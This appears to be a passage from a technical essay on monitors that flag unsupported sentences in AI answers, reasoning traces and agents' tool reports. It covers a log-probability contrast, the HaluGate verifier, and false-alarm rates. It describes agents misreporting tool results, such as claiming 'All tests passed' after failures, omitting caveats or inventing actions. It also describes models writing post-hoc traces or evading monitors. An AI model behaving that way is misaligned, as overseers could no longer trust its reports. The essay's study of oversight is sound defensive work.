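In late 2026, several leading commercial models don't return token probabilities. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, developers should remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them, by design.

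Some other services do return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them on request. DeepInfra offers them for each generated token, with up to 20 alternatives (*Log Probabilities*).

Probabilities for generated tokens cover only the run with the source. Without the source, the model would write a different answer, and the service would report that answer's probabilities instead. If the service lets a developer supply the start of an answer, the developer can slowly work around this by requesting one token at a time without the source and looking for the original token among the alternatives.

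The original token may not be among the 20 alternatives listed for the run without the source. Suppose the token had probability 0.80 with the source, and the least likely alternative on the list has probability 0.001. The missing token can't be more probable than that, so its gap is at least ln(0.80/0.001), or about 6.7 nats. This shows that the token depends strongly on the source, although the exact average for the sentence remains unknown.

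A more practical solution is to run an open model as a separate scorer. Bouke's accuracy figures already reflect this arrangement, because none of the six scorers had written the benchmark answers. But the operator loses direct evidence about the generator. Suppose a hosted model recalls a fact from training and cites a document that supports it. If the scorer doesn't know the fact, the gap will be large. The monitor would correctly pass the claim as grounded, but an auditor couldn't conclude that the hosted model had used the document.

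Replacing the scorer can also make an existing detector unreliable. Shapiro and colleagues trained one detector on log-probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B and then gave it log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5-7B. Its F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, close to the 0.507 expected from guessing at random in proportion to the label frequencies. A simple threshold on the gap might transfer better than a trained network, but an operator should still reset it whenever the scorer changes.

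### Rare errors and false alarms

Bouke's score can be computed without labels, but choosing its threshold requires labelled examples. These should contain about the same proportion of unsupported sentences as the live system's output. In the RAGTruth sample, about 13% of sentences were unsupported, partly because Bouke chose equal numbers of answers with and without hallucinations. The share in ordinary use may be much lower.

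The following illustration assumes that 5% of sentences are unsupported and that the threshold flags 10% of the supported ones. It also assumes that suspicion scores for both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(d - 1.28)$$

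The table shows the results of these formulas for 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unsupported, using the AUCs of the gap and the model judge on RAGTruth.

| | Gap (AUC 0.745) | Model judge (AUC 0.853) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences caught | 18 (36%) | 29 (58%) |
| Supported sentences flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 23% |
| Unsupported share of unflagged sentences | 3.6% | 2.4% |

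Even with the judge, more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. At the same gap threshold, 35% of flags would be correct if 13% of sentences were unsupported, so a test on RAGTruth would overstate the monitor's precision here by a factor of about two.

Even with a stricter threshold, at which the monitor flags only 1% of supported sentences, about 30% of its flags are right and it catches 8% of the unsupported sentences. These figures assume that scores follow normal distributions. Real scores won't do so exactly, and results at such an extreme threshold are especially sensitive to that assumption.

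Bouke suggests a cascade as future work, in which the gap is used to select sentences for a stronger verifier. Under the same assumptions, the small scorer would flag about 111 of the 1,000 sentences. Scoring every sentence and sending those 111 to the judge would take about 13% of the computation needed to judge all 1,000. But the judge would not receive the sentences that the scorer did not flag, so the cascade could catch at most 32% of the unsupported ones.

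MiniCheck could check all 1,000 sentences for about a quarter of the cascade's cost. Judging from its AUC, it would catch about 53% of the unsupported ones at the same false-alarm rate. A looser first threshold would let the cascade catch more but would also send more sentences to the judge. The gap therefore looks like a poor first stage when a suitable trained verifier is available.

### Auditing a reasoning trace

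A monitor can also check the steps that led to an answer. Karim and colleagues prompt a model to write its reasoning as a list of short claims, each with the labeled passages it relies on and, optionally, a stated confidence. A separate verifier model then estimates the probability that the evidence supports each claim, once with the full context and once with the contents of the cited passages replaced by "[REDACTED]".

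The audit then applies the bits-to-trust test described earlier, using the model's stated confidence as the required probability. If the observed information is less than the required amount, the audit flags the step because its stated confidence is higher than the evidence justifies.

Suppose a model outputs a confidence of 0.95 for a step, and the verifier gives the step a probability of 0.60 with the cited passages and 0.10 without them. The audit flags the step because the observed amount, 0.75 nats, is less than the required 1.99 nats. As in the earlier cases, comparing 0.60 with 0.95 directly would also flag it.

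The reported tests used a required probability of 0.75. In the synthetic tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct had to look up a value at two distances in the prompt. The results for QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark, are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On this benchmark, a claim counted as passing only if it passed with every null input. All figures are percentages, and the overall accuracy for QuALITY is calculated from the other columns.

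| Test | Correct overall | Passed the audit | Correct among passed | Correct among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, 1,024 tokens | 98.3 | 54.8 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Lookup, 2,048 tokens | 87.0 | 68.6 | 99.5 | 63.7 |
| QuALITY | 66.1 | 21.1 | 83.3 | 61.5 |

Answers that passed the audit were more likely to be correct in all three tests, especially in the longer lookup task, where the audit flagged nearly all the errors. But at 1,024 tokens, where errors were rare, 97% of the flagged answers were correct. On QuALITY, the audit flagged almost four-fifths of the answers, and most of those were also correct.

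In another lookup test, a small change in probability reversed every verdict because the threshold was fixed at 0.75. The average probability with the full context was 0.728 at a distance of 1,024 tokens, and no traces passed. At 2,048 tokens, the average was 0.841, and all of them passed.

These tests measured whether final answers were correct, so they don't show how often the audit identified the step that went wrong. They also don't compare the audit with a simple threshold on the verifier's full-context probability, so we can't tell whether redaction adds anything. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could choose its answer first and then write a valid-looking trace, so passing the audit doesn't prove that the written steps produced the answer.

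### HaluGate, a verifier built for live systems

HaluGate, described in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, checks a running system's answers for unsupported words. It uses the text of the source and the answer, so it doesn't need the generator's probabilities.

The system has three small models:

- A classifier decides whether the user's prompt calls for factual checking. It had 96.4% accuracy on validation data and takes about 12 milliseconds.
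- A token classifier reads the source, question and answer, then marks unsupported words in the answer.
- An NLI model compares each marked phrase with the source. It discards phrases that the source supports and labels the others as contradicted or merely unsupported.

In vLLM's example, a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built from 1887 to 1889 and is 330 meters tall, but the model answers "1950" and "500 meters". HaluGate marks both phrases as contradictions. An operator can have it log the result, attach a warning for other software to read, add a warning to the answer, or block the answer.

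The full check adds 76 milliseconds in a typical case and 162 in a slow one, far less than the 5 to 30 seconds it takes to generate an answer, according to vLLM. Longer sources take more time. The token classifier alone needs about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000.

The accuracy is less impressive. The token classifier has an F1 of only 59% for unsupported words. It misses nearly half of them, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The NLI model can remove false alarms but can't recover phrases that the token classifier missed, so the full system must also miss nearly half of the unsupported words, even if the NLI model makes no mistakes. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the full system, so its statement that HaluGate "will catch" such errors before users do is too strong.

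The claimed efficiency gain is also doubtful. vLLM reports that skipping non-factual prompts makes the system 72.2% more efficient, but also that only about 35% of prompts are non-factual. If all prompts took equally long to check, skipping these would save at most about 35% of the checking time.

No published test seems to compare HaluGate with the gap on the same live traffic. For a hosted model that hides its probabilities, HaluGate is easier to add because it runs on an ordinary processor and needs no large scorer. The gap may still be useful for documents unlike HaluGate's training data.

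### Agents' reports of their tool results

AI agents call tools, such as databases and test programs, and then report the results to the user. The contrast can be applied here with the tool's output as the source and the agent's report as the answer. This use looks promising because many tool results are recent or private, so they are unlikely to be in the scorer's training data.

None of the detection studies discussed here measured the gap on agents' reports of their own tool results. Murphy and colleagues used context-aware decoding in agents but measured whether the final answers were correct. HaluGate is designed for tool results, but the Eiffel Tower case is an illustration, and vLLM doesn't report accuracy on real agent reports.

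In an invented example, a test program reports three failures, but an agent writes "All tests passed". A separate scorer might give the tokens of that claim an average probability of 0.02 with the program's output and 0.50 without it. The gap of −3.2 nats would be a clear warning. The agent itself might be a worse scorer, because whatever led it to write the false claim could also make the claim probable when it scores its own report.

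The contrast would miss other kinds of misreporting. *Using GPT-5.6* warns that a program can return the correct records while the agent's message omits a required field, citation or caveat. An omitted caveat has no tokens to score, so finding it requires comparing the tool's output with the message. If the agent never ran the tests, there is no output to remove, and a log of tool calls would show that more directly.

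Another problem is that an agent may copy a result into its notes and use those notes to write the report. Removing only the original tool output would leave the result in the notes, so a correct report could have a small gap. A study would therefore need to remove every copy of the result, and it should test false numbers, omissions and invented actions separately.

### Review instead of silent filtering

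The illustration above supports Bouke's advice to use the contrast to decide what a person should check first. A reviewer would find an unsupported sentence 5% of the time by checking at random, and 16% of the time by checking sentences that the gap flags. The monitor therefore roughly triples the errors found for the same work, even though most flags are wrong.

The same numbers are a reason not to delete flagged sentences automatically. About 84% of the deleted sentences would be supported by the source, and some could contain information the reader needs. Even at the stricter threshold, about 70% of deletions would be mistakes. Bouke also warns that users could stop checking if a filter deletes sentences silently, even though most unsupported sentences would remain.

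Reviewers can reject a flag if they can see it. Bouke suggests highlighting the sentences with low gaps and showing a candidate passage for each of the others. Reviewers can also use these passages to judge whether the source is reliable, which the gap doesn't measure.

Automatic blocking would require stronger evidence that the monitor resists deliberate evasion, which Bouke didn't measure. Bouke assumes an honest generator that occasionally adds something unsupported, so the accuracy figures don't apply when a model or user is trying to get false claims past the monitor.

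People also need to check some sentences that the monitor doesn't flag. Shapiro and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical uses of their detector, and warn that people tend to trust automatic quality scores too much. In the illustration, a random sample of 100 unflagged sentences would contain three or four unsupported ones on average. Regular samples would let an operator estimate how many errors the monitor misses and adjust the threshold when that number changes.
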